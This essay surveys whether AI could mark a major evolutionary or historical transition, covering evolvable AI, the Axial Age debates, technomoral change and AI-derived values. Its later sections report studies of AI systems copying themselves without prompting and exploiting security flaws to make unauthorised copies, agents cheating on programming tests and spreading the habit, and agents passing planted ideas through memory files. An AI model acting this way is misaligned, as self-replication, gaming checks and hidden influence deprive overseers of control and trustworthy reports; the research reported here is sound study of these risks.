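He illustrates the idea with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differ only in whether they glow red or green. Two colleagues grew mixtures of the strains in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the mixtures, moved two samples of about a hundred cells from each into fresh wells and discarded the other 30. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grow faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to an even balance, both colours survived. The experimenters had made the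 mixtures reproduce as units, although the cells could not do this themselves. Mathematical models suggest that the cells could eventually evolve interactions that kept the balance without the experimenters' selection.

For people, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and requiring parents to copy the contents of their devices onto a new one for each child. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and an AI shaped by their parents. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the combination. Rainey suggests that copying from one parent would work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which would probably come into conflict and harm the offspring if inherited from both parents. He also worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what parents pass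 on.

Rainey argues that AI differs from the tools people have handed down for a very long time. A hammer can hardly respond to its owner, he says, whereas AI learns from people and changes what they do in return. People and AI could therefore become dependent on each other much faster.

Parts of this already happen. Parents pass on phones and set up their children's devices with their own apps and subscriptions. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), which describes later work by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, lists social influence, feedback loops and growing dependence on AI as early signs.

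But children don't have to use their parents' AI. Most chatbots run on a company's servers, where huge numbers of people share the same few models. What is specific to each user is mostly settings and stored conversations, and users can switch to a competitor. AI therefore spreads more like the bacteria in bean roots than like mitochondria. The process would also be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, but 35 human generations would take about a thousand years. Companies replace their AI models every few months or years.

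Rainey (2026) describes two other routes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. In the first, large AI systems that do not reproduce could still change which people do well, and he thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. This would influence human evolution without creating a new unit. In the second, AI systems might reproduce by themselves and then form partnerships with people.

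He also suggests that companies, which compete but do not normally have offspring, could become units of selection. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, a copy of that system could recruit new staff elsewhere and build a similar company. Fast-food chains already do something like this with manuals, although head office usually decides where to open the next branch. Companies could go through many more generations in a century than families can, so this route seems more plausible than inherited phones.

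Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control of it. The archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which runs the eukaryotic cell, while the bacterium's descendants became the mitochondria, which supply its energy. Humans could end up in a position like that of the mitochondria, even though they made AI.

### Pairs that adapt to each other

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats a person and an AI system as a pair that thinks together. The AI may be only an instrument, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, or a collaborator, as language models often are. In the closest pairs, perception and decisions are spread across both partners. These pairs can be powerful, but they can also strengthen the user's mistakes, for example when a lonely user becomes attached to a chatbot that keeps agreeing.

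According to Solé and colleagues, people and AI already adapt to each other. People change how they work to suit AI, and developers use the results to train later systems. Solé and colleagues compare this to Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during life. If AI gained real agency and began to evolve by itself, the process could become Darwinian, and human-AI pairs might eventually become a unit of selection.

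The mathematical model in *Cognition spaces* is about something else, however. It follows the spread of phrases and ideas among people and language models:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}) + \text{gains from mutation} - \text{losses to mutation}$$

Here x_i is how common idea i is, f_i is how readily it spreads, and f̄ is the average for all ideas. An idea becomes more common if it spreads better than average, or if people and models often turn other ideas into it. People forget faster than language models do, so models can keep old ideas in circulation.

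This is a sensible way to study how phrases spread between chatbots and their users. But only ideas reproduce in the model, not pairs, so it gives little support to the claim that pairs could be a unit of selection. Solé and colleagues accept that a stable new individual would also need some way to align incentives and suppress conflict. This condition has not been met either. For example, a company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has an interest that its users may not share.

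### AI that evolves by itself

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a more alarming proposal in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026. They argue that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. In their breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy, much as farmers choose which bulls to breed from. In their ecosystem scenario, nobody makes that choice, and the systems best at surviving and spreading become common.

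Such systems could evolve faster than animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that they could inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. They might also borrow from one another, looking for code that would help them survive and adding it to their own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria.

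Some of the ingredients for evolution in AI systems already exist. Companies train models on the output of other models, which passes traits from one to the next. Developers publish modified versions of downloadable models, and other developers modify the popular ones again. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies.

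They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. The missing step is a lasting population of AI systems that copy themselves with inherited differences and compete without people choosing the winners. A model trained on another model's output does not count, because a company chose both the source model and whether to keep the result.

Even if this happened, it might not be a major transition in the sense of forming a new individual. Szathmáry has warned that AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement would be a catastrophe, but it would not combine humans and AI into a larger whole, just as grey squirrels did not combine with the red squirrels they replaced. It would fit better as a change in inheritance. Human culture already passes on acquired knowledge, but each child has to learn it again, whereas an AI system can pass on an exact copy of everything it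 has learned to its successor.

### Analogy or biology

One objection is that these proposals apply biological terms to something that is not biological. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that a machine that improves itself is not reproducing, and that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to copy themselves completely without human help. *Self-Concern Across Scales* adds that AI agents have no heritable mutations and do not die. Programmers can simulate evolution, but then they choose what counts as fitness.

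The usual reply is that natural selection can act on anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences, with or without cells or DNA, as long as some of those differences affect how many offspring it leaves. A population of programs that met these conditions would literally be evolving. That seems right, and the demand for copying without human help already implies it, since a machine could meet that demand. The objection still has force as of 2026, though. AI systems have copied themselves in tests, but people supply the computers and decide which systems to develop further.

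The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a different objection in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He accepts that AI may evolve through selection, but sees it as more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. He argues that selection does not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on what people select for and who controls reproduction.

Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that deceived people could also gain the means to copy itself, which would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem one. They argue that governments should act before the evidence is conclusive because so much is at stake.

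Boudry describes the present better, because companies still choose which models to train, sell and retire. But unauthorised copying suggests that this control already depends partly on computer security. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators have no measurable criterion for when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

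As a rough guide, Szathmáry wrote in 2015 that a population is "definitely on its way" to a major transition if units that used to reproduce independently join together, benefit from combining their abilities and inherit in some new way. People and AI clearly benefit from working together, and copying a trained model is arguably a new kind of inheritance. But humans and AI do not meet the first condition, because AI does not yet reproduce independently.

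### Thresholds of complexity

The historian David Christian uses a looser criterion, which farming and industry do meet. He is a pioneer of big history, which treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one story. He divides that story at eight thresholds: the Big Bang, the first stars, new chemical elements, the Earth and solar system, life, humans, farming and the modern revolution, which includes industrialisation. At each threshold, existing ingredients come together under the right conditions and form something more complex, with properties the ingredients lacked.

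The new property at the human threshold is collective learning, the ability to share knowledge through language so fully that it builds up over generations. This is close to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's reason for ending their list with language. Christian continues to farming and industry because he is interested in complexity of any kind, whether or not anything new reproduces.

Christian's scheme gives the expected answer for the clear cases, and it leaves out the telephone and electricity. But it has no fixed rule for how much more complex something has to become to count as a threshold. Cities and computers also combined old ingredients into something with new properties, yet he treats them as developments within a threshold.

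AI might mark a ninth threshold, because people are no longer the only ones adding to the shared stock of knowledge, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show. It might equally be a late product of the modern revolution, since it runs on that revolution's electricity and learned mostly from what people had written. A historian could defend either view from the same facts.

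## Changes in values as the mark of a new age

David Christian's list of thresholds has nothing between farming and the modern revolution. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers thought the most important turning point in history came between the two, and was a change in what people believed. In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949), he argued that between 800 and 200 BCE, thinkers in China, India, Iran, Israel and Greece began to question their inherited customs and rulers and to look for ethical rules that applied to everyone. These thinkers included Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers. Jaspers called the period the Axial Age because he saw it as the axis of world history.

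Jaspers believed that these regions had hardly been in contact, so the similar timing was a puzzle. He was writing just after the Second World War and hoped that a shared turning point would give divided peoples something in common.

The Axial Age is the main challenge to criteria based on tools. Iron and coins were spreading through much of Eurasia at the time, but Karl Jaspers did not define the age by either. Nearly everyone went on farming, and none of the economic growth modes Robin Hanson identifies begins or ends near this period. Yet billions of people still follow religions that began in those centuries or grew out of ones that did. If Jaspers was right, a society can go through a transition while its people get their food in much the same way, and a technology marks such a transition only if it helps to change their values.

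### Judging the king

The Israeli sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt turned Jaspers's idea into a claim about politics. In the older kingdoms, he argued, the king was a god or the gods' agent, and his rule was part of the natural order. Axial thinkers described a higher order, such as God's law, and said the existing world fell short of it. A king could therefore be in the wrong, and prophets or scholars who claimed to understand the higher order could tell him so. Eisenstadt thought independent law and ideas of rights grew out of this.

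The American sociologist Robert Bellah was more interested in how people thought. He borrowed the psychologist Merlin Donald's scheme, in which human culture came to rely first on imitation, then on myth and finally on theory. In a culture based on myth, people explain a custom with a story about how it began. Theory starts when someone asks whether the story is true, or what would make any custom just. Bellah called this second-order thinking, or thinking about thinking, and argued that it first became important in the Axial Age.

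Bellah, the philosopher Charles Taylor and the Egyptologist Jan Assmann all connect the change with writing, as Goody and Watt connected Greek logic with it. This would make a technology a cause of the Axial Age after all. But Egyptians and Mesopotamians had been writing for more than two thousand years by 800 BCE, so writing alone cannot explain the date. Assmann answers that the important step was collecting certain texts into a fixed canon, which later scholars had to interpret. This explanation fits India less well, because the Buddha's followers passed on his teaching by memory for several centuries before they wrote it down. Writing therefore can't have been necessary in every region, though it probably helped in some.

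### What the Seshat team counted

Jaspers chose his own examples, and a scholar who looks for Axial thinkers in only five regions and six centuries will not find out whether any lived in other places or periods. Researchers built Seshat, a databank of world history, to test such claims. They break a broad idea into simple traits, then ask historians and archaeologists which societies had each trait in each century.

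Whitehouse, François and colleagues, in *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, list 12 principles that earlier writers had associated with the age:

1. Moralistic punishment: a human or supernatural authority punishes wrongdoing.
2. Moralising norms: people have a duty to watch for wrongdoing in their community and discourage it.
3. Promotion of cooperation: society encourages and rewards helpful behaviour.
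4. All-knowing supernatural beings who punish sins and reward virtue.
5. Rulers are not gods.
6. The same moral rules apply to elites and commoners.
7. The same moral rules apply to rulers and commoners.
8. A formal legal code.
9. The law applies equally to all citizens.
10. Constraints on the ruler, such as a veto or the need for priests' approval.
11. Bureaucracy: trained and salaried officials run the government.
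12. Impeachment: people can remove a ruler who abuses power.

The Seshat team first applied the list to ten regions in 2018. Five were the ones Jaspers had used, and the others were Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan. The team scored each region century by century over five millennia, giving one point for each trait it had. If Jaspers was right, his five regions should have had low scores before 800 BCE and much higher ones by 200 BCE, and the rest should have caught up later.

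The scores did not follow this pattern. The region that is now Israel and Palestine already had 10 of the 12 traits before 800 BCE. In Greece, most people continued to worship gods who cared about correct ritual and took little interest in morals, regardless of what the philosophers taught. China moved in the opposite direction on one trait, since the idea of a divine ruler dates only from its first emperor, in the third century BCE.

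*Was There Ever an Axial Age?* is the closing chapter of a survey that Daniel Hoyer and Jenny Reddish edited in 2019. The survey covers 13 regions: the Mediterranean Basin, North Africa, West Africa, the southern Levant, Anatolia, south-western Iran, South Asia, the Middle Yellow River Valley, the Lower Mekong Basin, East Asia, Hawaii, the Middle Mississippi and the Central Andes. A separate chapter covers places where large states arrived late, such as Borneo and Siberia.

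The change came early in some regions and late in others. Well before 800 BCE, Egyptians believed that everyone from farmers to the pharaoh should live a just life. The Hittites of Bronze Age Anatolia had formal laws that applied throughout society, although anyone who challenged the king's judgment could be put to death. In the Lower Mekong, the best evidence of an Axial change comes from the early second millennium CE, long after Hindu beliefs had arrived. The largest concentrations of the 12 principles came in the 2,000 years after Jaspers's period. Regions also lost principles as well as gaining them. Italy, for example, became more moralistic under Christianity but also more autocratic.

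Jaspers was also wrong that the Axial Age traditions developed in isolation. Judaism, Zoroastrianism and Greek philosophy developed partly through the exchange of ideas, and all three drew a good deal from older Egyptian, Hittite and Mesopotamian traditions.

These results are strong evidence against a single age but weaker evidence against Bellah's account, because a databank cannot directly record how people thought. Several of the principles also describe any well-organised state. Egypt scored highly at an early date partly because it had courts and officials, and Jaspers would not have disputed that it had them. But if second-order thinking leaves no trace in law, religion or government, it is hard to see how anyone could use it to date a transition.

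Abrutyn argues in *Reconceptualizing the Axial Age as the re-emergence of transcendence* that the Axial Age introduced a new kind of institution. In his account, rituals have given people in every kind of society a sense of something beyond everyday life, so the Axial thinkers did not invent it. About 5,000 years ago, kings and their priests began to control access to it. In the first millennium BCE, religious leaders set up organisations separate from both palace and family, and offered ordinary people access on new terms. Abrutyn's approach resembles Childe's approach to cities and is easier to test than Bellah's, because historians can date a monastery more reliably than a way of thinking.

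### A threshold of a million people

Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the uneven dates to the size of societies. In a village everyone knows who cheats, and gossip, shame and family ties keep most people in line. These methods work less well among strangers, so the first large states relied on force. Fewer than 10% of the small societies in Seshat practised human sacrifice, compared with over 80% of complex chiefdoms and early states. The practice became rare again in the very largest societies.

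Rulers can no longer rely on force once a state is so large and diverse that rival factions can organise coups and revolts. Whitehouse and colleagues call this point the megasociety threshold and put it at roughly a million people. Above it, a state that doesn't treat its subjects somewhat more fairly risks breaking up or being conquered by a neighbour. The Persian Empire, the first to rule tens of millions of people, adopted Zoroastrianism, and the emperor Ashoka promoted Buddhism across much of India.

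On this account, the new religions mostly revived an old morality. Researchers who studied descriptions of 60 societies found seven rules that all the societies approved of, such as returning favours and dividing resources fairly. Early states had overridden some of these rules, and the Axial religions restored them with the help of priests, scriptures and law.

The Inca empire does not fit this pattern well, because it ruled far more than a million people with hardly any of the 12 principles. Whitehouse and colleagues admit that they cannot explain it. If they are broadly right, a change of values is a late consequence of societies growing larger, and farming contributed greatly to that growth. The Axial Age would then be a later stage of the transition that farming began.

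The values people preach can also differ greatly from those they live by. Christian writers in the late Roman Empire taught that anyone could be saved, but they also quoted the Bible to justify slavery and the inferior position of women. Buddhist societies kept slaves too. Anyone who uses values as a criterion has to decide whether preaching them is enough. If only practice counts, much of what Jaspers admired came far later, since most countries that abolished slavery did so in the nineteenth century or afterwards.

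### Twenty thousand kilocalories

Wealth is another possible explanation. Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015), including Ian Morris, who designed the index of social development, tested it in *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*. They studied the river valleys of China, the eastern Mediterranean and the Ganges valley, where religions that stressed self-discipline appeared between about 500 and 300 BCE. Energy capture had risen exceptionally fast in these regions just beforehand. Moralising religions rarely appeared in societies that captured less than about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, and were much more likely above that level. In their statistical model, neither population nor political complexity explained the timing.

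Their explanation comes from life history theory, which biologists use to study how living things divide their effort between quick rewards and long-term investment. People who are unsure of next year's food have good reason to take what they can get now, while people with more security can be more patient and cooperative, and may come to admire religions that preach those virtues. In Isegoria's *Moralizing Religions*, Baumard says that affluence changed people's psychology, which then changed their religion.

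If so, better-off people today should also hold more moralising beliefs than their poorer neighbours. Researchers looked for this pattern in eight very different societies and found no reliable sign of it. That counts against the psychological explanation, although affluence could have worked in another way, such as by funding schools and cities.

Causation may also run from religion to affluence. In Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, the evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi says that religion may make people cooperate more, and that this cooperation makes them richer. Baumard and colleagues can reply that energy capture rose first, but that depends on knowing when the religions began, and the dates come from texts that may have been written long after the beliefs arose.

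Even if the threshold is right, it can't help predict when the values of industrial societies might change again, because those societies are already far above 20,000.

### Unknown gods

Crespi's suggestion is close to the Big Gods hypothesis, which the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and others developed. People who believe that a god watches them and punishes cheating can more easily trust strangers who share the belief, so groups with such gods should be able to grow larger. On this theory, moralising gods should appear before large, complex societies do.

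Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*. They used Seshat data on more than 400 societies over 10,000 years. In the 12 regions where they could compare growth before and after the first record of a moralising god, social complexity had grown faster before. The gods usually appeared after a society had passed about a million people, and this finding became the main evidence for the megasociety threshold.

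Archaeologists can estimate a town's population from its ruins, but they usually need a text to learn whether its people feared divine punishment. In the data for Hawaii, moralising gods first appear when Europeans arrived and wrote about them.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that Seshat had no information about moralising gods for 490 of the 801 observations in the analysis, or 61%. The computer code had turned every one of these unknowns into an absence, and the article did not mention this step. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*, an earlier version of the criticism, calculated that 98% of all the absences came from it. These figures imply roughly the following totals:

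| Moralising gods | As Seshat recorded them | As the 2019 study analysed them |
|---|---|---|
| Present | about 300 | about 300 |
| Absent | about 10 | about 500 |
| Unknown | 490 | 0 |

The study was therefore mostly measuring which societies had left records. The societies for which Seshat had information had an average population of 3.9 million, and nearly all had writing, while those for which it had none averaged about 7,000 people and had no writing.

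The result reversed when Beheim and colleagues left out the unknowns, and also when they handled the missing data in two other standard ways. They estimated that the gods appeared several centuries before the first records of them, and before the main rise in complexity. Moving each recorded first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data, was also enough to reverse the original result.

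The original team replied, in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, that this correction ignored conquest. Some regions got their first moralising god from an empire that was already complex, so an earlier date would put the god there before the conquerors who brought it. The objection is fair for those regions, but Beheim and colleagues repeated the test on the six regions where neither conquest nor missionaries had brought the gods, and got similar results.

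The original authors retracted their article in 2021, after a reanalysis that, according to Retraction Watch (2021), weakened their conclusions. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2021) corrected the errors, added data and used a more direct test of causes. They again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising gods.

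Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, replaced a yes-or-no measure of moralising religion with ten variables, including whether punishment comes in this life or the next. They tested whether conditions in one century predicted changes in later ones. Warfare and plentiful resources seemed to drive both social complexity and moralising religion, neither of which directly caused the other. If that is right, it undermines both the Big Gods hypothesis and the idea that growing past a million people produced moralising religion.

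The later studies are better, but they still lack written evidence from societies that left none. Beheim and colleagues' correction also has a weakness. It leaves out the unknown cases, and almost all the known ones are large, literate societies, so the model must extrapolate from these to small societies. Beheim and colleagues admitted that it was unclear what the data could show in their current state. They also had some stake in the outcome, since Norenzayan was a co-author and six of them worked on another database of religious history. Still, anthropologists have described many small societies without writing that believe in spirits who punish wrongdoing, so treating every unknown as an absence was probably the worst available choice.

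The critics were able to find the problem because the original paper's data and code were public. The problem affects the study of the Axial Age as a whole. If only people who write leave evidence of moral reflection, moral reflection will seem to begin with writing, which may be partly why Bellah and Taylor found the two together.

### The pill and the plough

Recent changes in values have left much better evidence. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for the ways technologies alter moral beliefs and practices. Jeroen Hopster and colleagues (2022) studied historical cases in which a technology helped bring about a radical change in a group's morals. They found that a technology can unsettle a moral rule or help keep it in place, and can make a moral problem easier or harder to see. It can also change what people gain or lose by obeying the rule.

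John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra (2023) distinguish six ways in which this happens. The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, illustrates all of them:

| What the technology does | In the case of the pill |
|---|---|
| Adds an option | A woman can prevent pregnancy by taking a tablet. |
| Changes the cost of a choice | Sex carries a much smaller risk of pregnancy. |
| Makes new relationships possible | Couples can more easily live together for years without marrying or having children. |
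| Changes what people expect of each other | Men may come to assume that contraception is the woman's job. |
| Shifts the balance of power | A woman does not need her partner's cooperation. |
| Changes how people see a situation | Sex and having children look like separate matters. |

Before the pill, one argument for the rule against sex outside marriage was that breaking it could leave a woman with a child and no support. The pill made this much less likely, so the rule became harder to defend to anyone who did not accept it on religious grounds.

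The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz studied whether the pill affected marriage and work. American states gave young unmarried women legal access to it at different times, mostly through changes in the law made for other purposes. In states that gave access earlier, more women put off marriage and entered professions such as law and medicine. As with Dittmar's comparison of printing cities, the differences in timing make a causal claim more credible.

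However, the pill did not determine what people would conclude. Pope Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in 1968, and the Catholic Church still does, although many Catholics use it. Japanese attitudes to sex before marriage had relaxed a great deal before Japan approved the pill in 1999. The pill probably sped up a change that also had other causes, including women's education and paid work.

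The plough, another of Hopster and colleagues' cases, had a slower effect. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working the soil with a hoe, so where people used ploughs, men did more of the farming and women worked more at home. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs still hold less equal views about women's work. The same is true of immigrants' children who grew up in families that no longer ploughed, which suggests that values the plough helped to shape can long outlast its use.

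These cases make it harder to use a change of values as a criterion on its own. The pill changed what millions of people thought about sex, marriage and work, yet it did not start a new stage of civilisation. Farming did start one, but no one knows what people believed when farming began. A criterion based on values would need a measure of how many of a society's moral rules had changed and how deeply, and neither Jaspers nor the Seshat team provides one.

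### New questions for old values

AI has already begun to produce technomoral change in everyday rules. Now that a chatbot can write a student's essay, teachers and students disagree about how much help counts as cheating. The Fields medallists who objected to companies testing their models on open problems were arguing about a question that hardly arose before 2026, because nobody could have settled hundreds of such problems at once.

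In both cases people are applying familiar values to new situations. The teachers still care about honesty, and the mathematicians want to protect understanding, which they already valued. Jaspers had a larger change in mind, in which people judge even their rulers by standards their grandparents did not have. No such change is visible in December 2026, but it would be surprising to see one just four years after the release of ChatGPT. Chinese emperors made Confucius's teaching official doctrine more than three centuries after his death.

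## Value systems produced by AI and whether they would matter

So far, AI has mostly led people to apply familiar values to new situations, but it might also supply values itself. An AI-generated value system would be a connected set of norms or ideals whose content came largely from AI systems rather than a human author. People use the term "AI values" in at least four senses, not all of which fit this definition.

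| Sense | Where the content comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values written for a model | its developer | a document telling a chatbot to be honest |
| Preferences that arise in training | patterns in the text it learned from | a consistent ranking of whose lives to save |
| Norms among AI agents | repeated contact between agents | a shared name, or a tolerated way of cheating |
| Doctrines that people adopt | text that an AI system wrote | a religion with AI-written scripture |

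The Axial religions mattered because their teachings were in some way new, stayed recognisable for centuries, passed from one generation to the next and shaped schools, courts and states. We can ask whether any values produced by AI meet the same criteria.

### Values written for a model

Developers write down how they want a model to behave and then train it to comply. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, has a much shorter equivalent. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), a file called SOUL.md sets out each agent's core principles, such as "be genuinely helpful", "have opinions" and "private things stay private".

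These ideals are not new. Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, borrowed from the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But no other AI values are as firmly built into institutions. A company can give the same principles to hundreds of millions of users in a day and train its next model on them.

People wrote the principles, so they are not a value system produced by AI, but AI does help to interpret them. In the method Anthropic introduced with its first constitution, a model judges possible answers against the document, and those judgments help to train the model. The model works out what the general principles mean in particular cases, much as judges do with a law.

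### Preferences nobody asked for

A model can also acquire values that its developer never wrote. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such values in 23 models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

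Models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore described the value of each outcome to a model as a bell curve, with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns the gap between the outcomes into a probability. If the means are one unit apart and each spread is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 92% of the time. When a single scale like this predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

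The scale worked better for larger models. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues think is because the models learned from much the same text.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this ratio from the model's choices, and they note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

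Later research casts doubt on how stable these preferences are. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two of the settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when writing school essays, but for none when writing news articles or Reddit posts.

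Trhlik and colleagues do not know whether the model's preferences change or only its prediction of what readers expect. Either way, a value that depends on whether the model is writing an essay or a video script is not very stable.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether preferences affect how well a model works. Seven models ranked outcomes coherently, then wrote entries for imaginary competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing the stakes. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome beat those for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The models could do better, since entries written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

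The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the values developers wanted seem to have affected the writing, while preferences they had not asked for did not. The comparison is imperfect because the harmful causes may also have been more extreme.

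AI preferences that nobody asked for could still matter if they influence the advice people receive. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences did show up in their advice about donations. With so many people using AI, even a slight bias could add up. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* describes a comparison in which GPT-4 was more favourable towards artificial general intelligence than any of three groups of people. Its author worries that societies could drift towards the values of the most popular AI systems, but accepts that the research does not show this happening.

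These preferences are new in the limited sense that nobody chose them. Later models may acquire similar ones from similar text, but no institution has deliberately adopted them.

### Customs among agents

AI agents increasingly work with one another, so they could also develop norms as a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a game for 24 agents. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five turns but was not told that it belonged to a group.

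With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. When the only choices were Q and M, for example, agents running one of the models began by choosing each about equally often, but their groups tended to settle on M, which a developer who tested only single agents would not have discovered.

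Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to change the custom. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Similar experiments with people suggest that about 25% is enough.

Nobody has a moral reason to prefer M to Q. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a rule with more at stake. He gave agents programming problems with a test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to write code that tricked the test. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

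In one experiment, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The record may have worked by showing agents how to cheat, by suggesting that cheating was allowed, or both. Permission alone had some effect. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this.

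The habit did not last well. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those who had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

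A custom that disappears when agents start afresh is more like a fad than a tradition, but written memory could make it last longer. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of six agents that were supposed to be programming, in which one agent had been told to spread an idea. One team took up the cause of whales, began a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in memory files, which remain after an agent loses its conversation. Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread. Agents can therefore pass on ideas, but people can still prevent this quite easily.

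### The Church of Molt

For AI to produce something like an Axial religion, people would have to adopt what it wrote. Yuval Noah Harari has long thought this possible. He warned in 2023 that AI might write or revise scripture, according to Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform*. At Davos in January 2026, Mediafax reports, he asked what would happen to religions based on sacred texts when the best reader of those texts was an AI. He also thought AI might create new religions, which he considers less absurd than it sounds because many religions already claim a non-human origin.

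An apparent example came the same month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people were only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January, and a day later an account announced the Church of Molt and its religion, Crustafarianism. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, explains that the religion's central image is a lobster shedding its shell. The shell stands for an agent's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. An agent that loses its context window also loses what it remembers, and the religion promises a kind of immortality to agents that discard what is stale and keep what is true.

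The church has rituals, prophets and five tenets, and according to its website it has 1,061 adherents. Hyde thinks it could count as a religion under a loose definition, since it has beliefs and practices, but she finds no real moral code. Much of its teaching is advice about good working habits, such as "Praise the bug report".

It is unclear how much of this was written by people. One user said their agent invented the faith overnight and they "woke up to 43 prophets", according to Refresher. But security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a flaw let people post under any agent's name.

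*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw agents normally wake up every few hours to check Moltbook, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting alone and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

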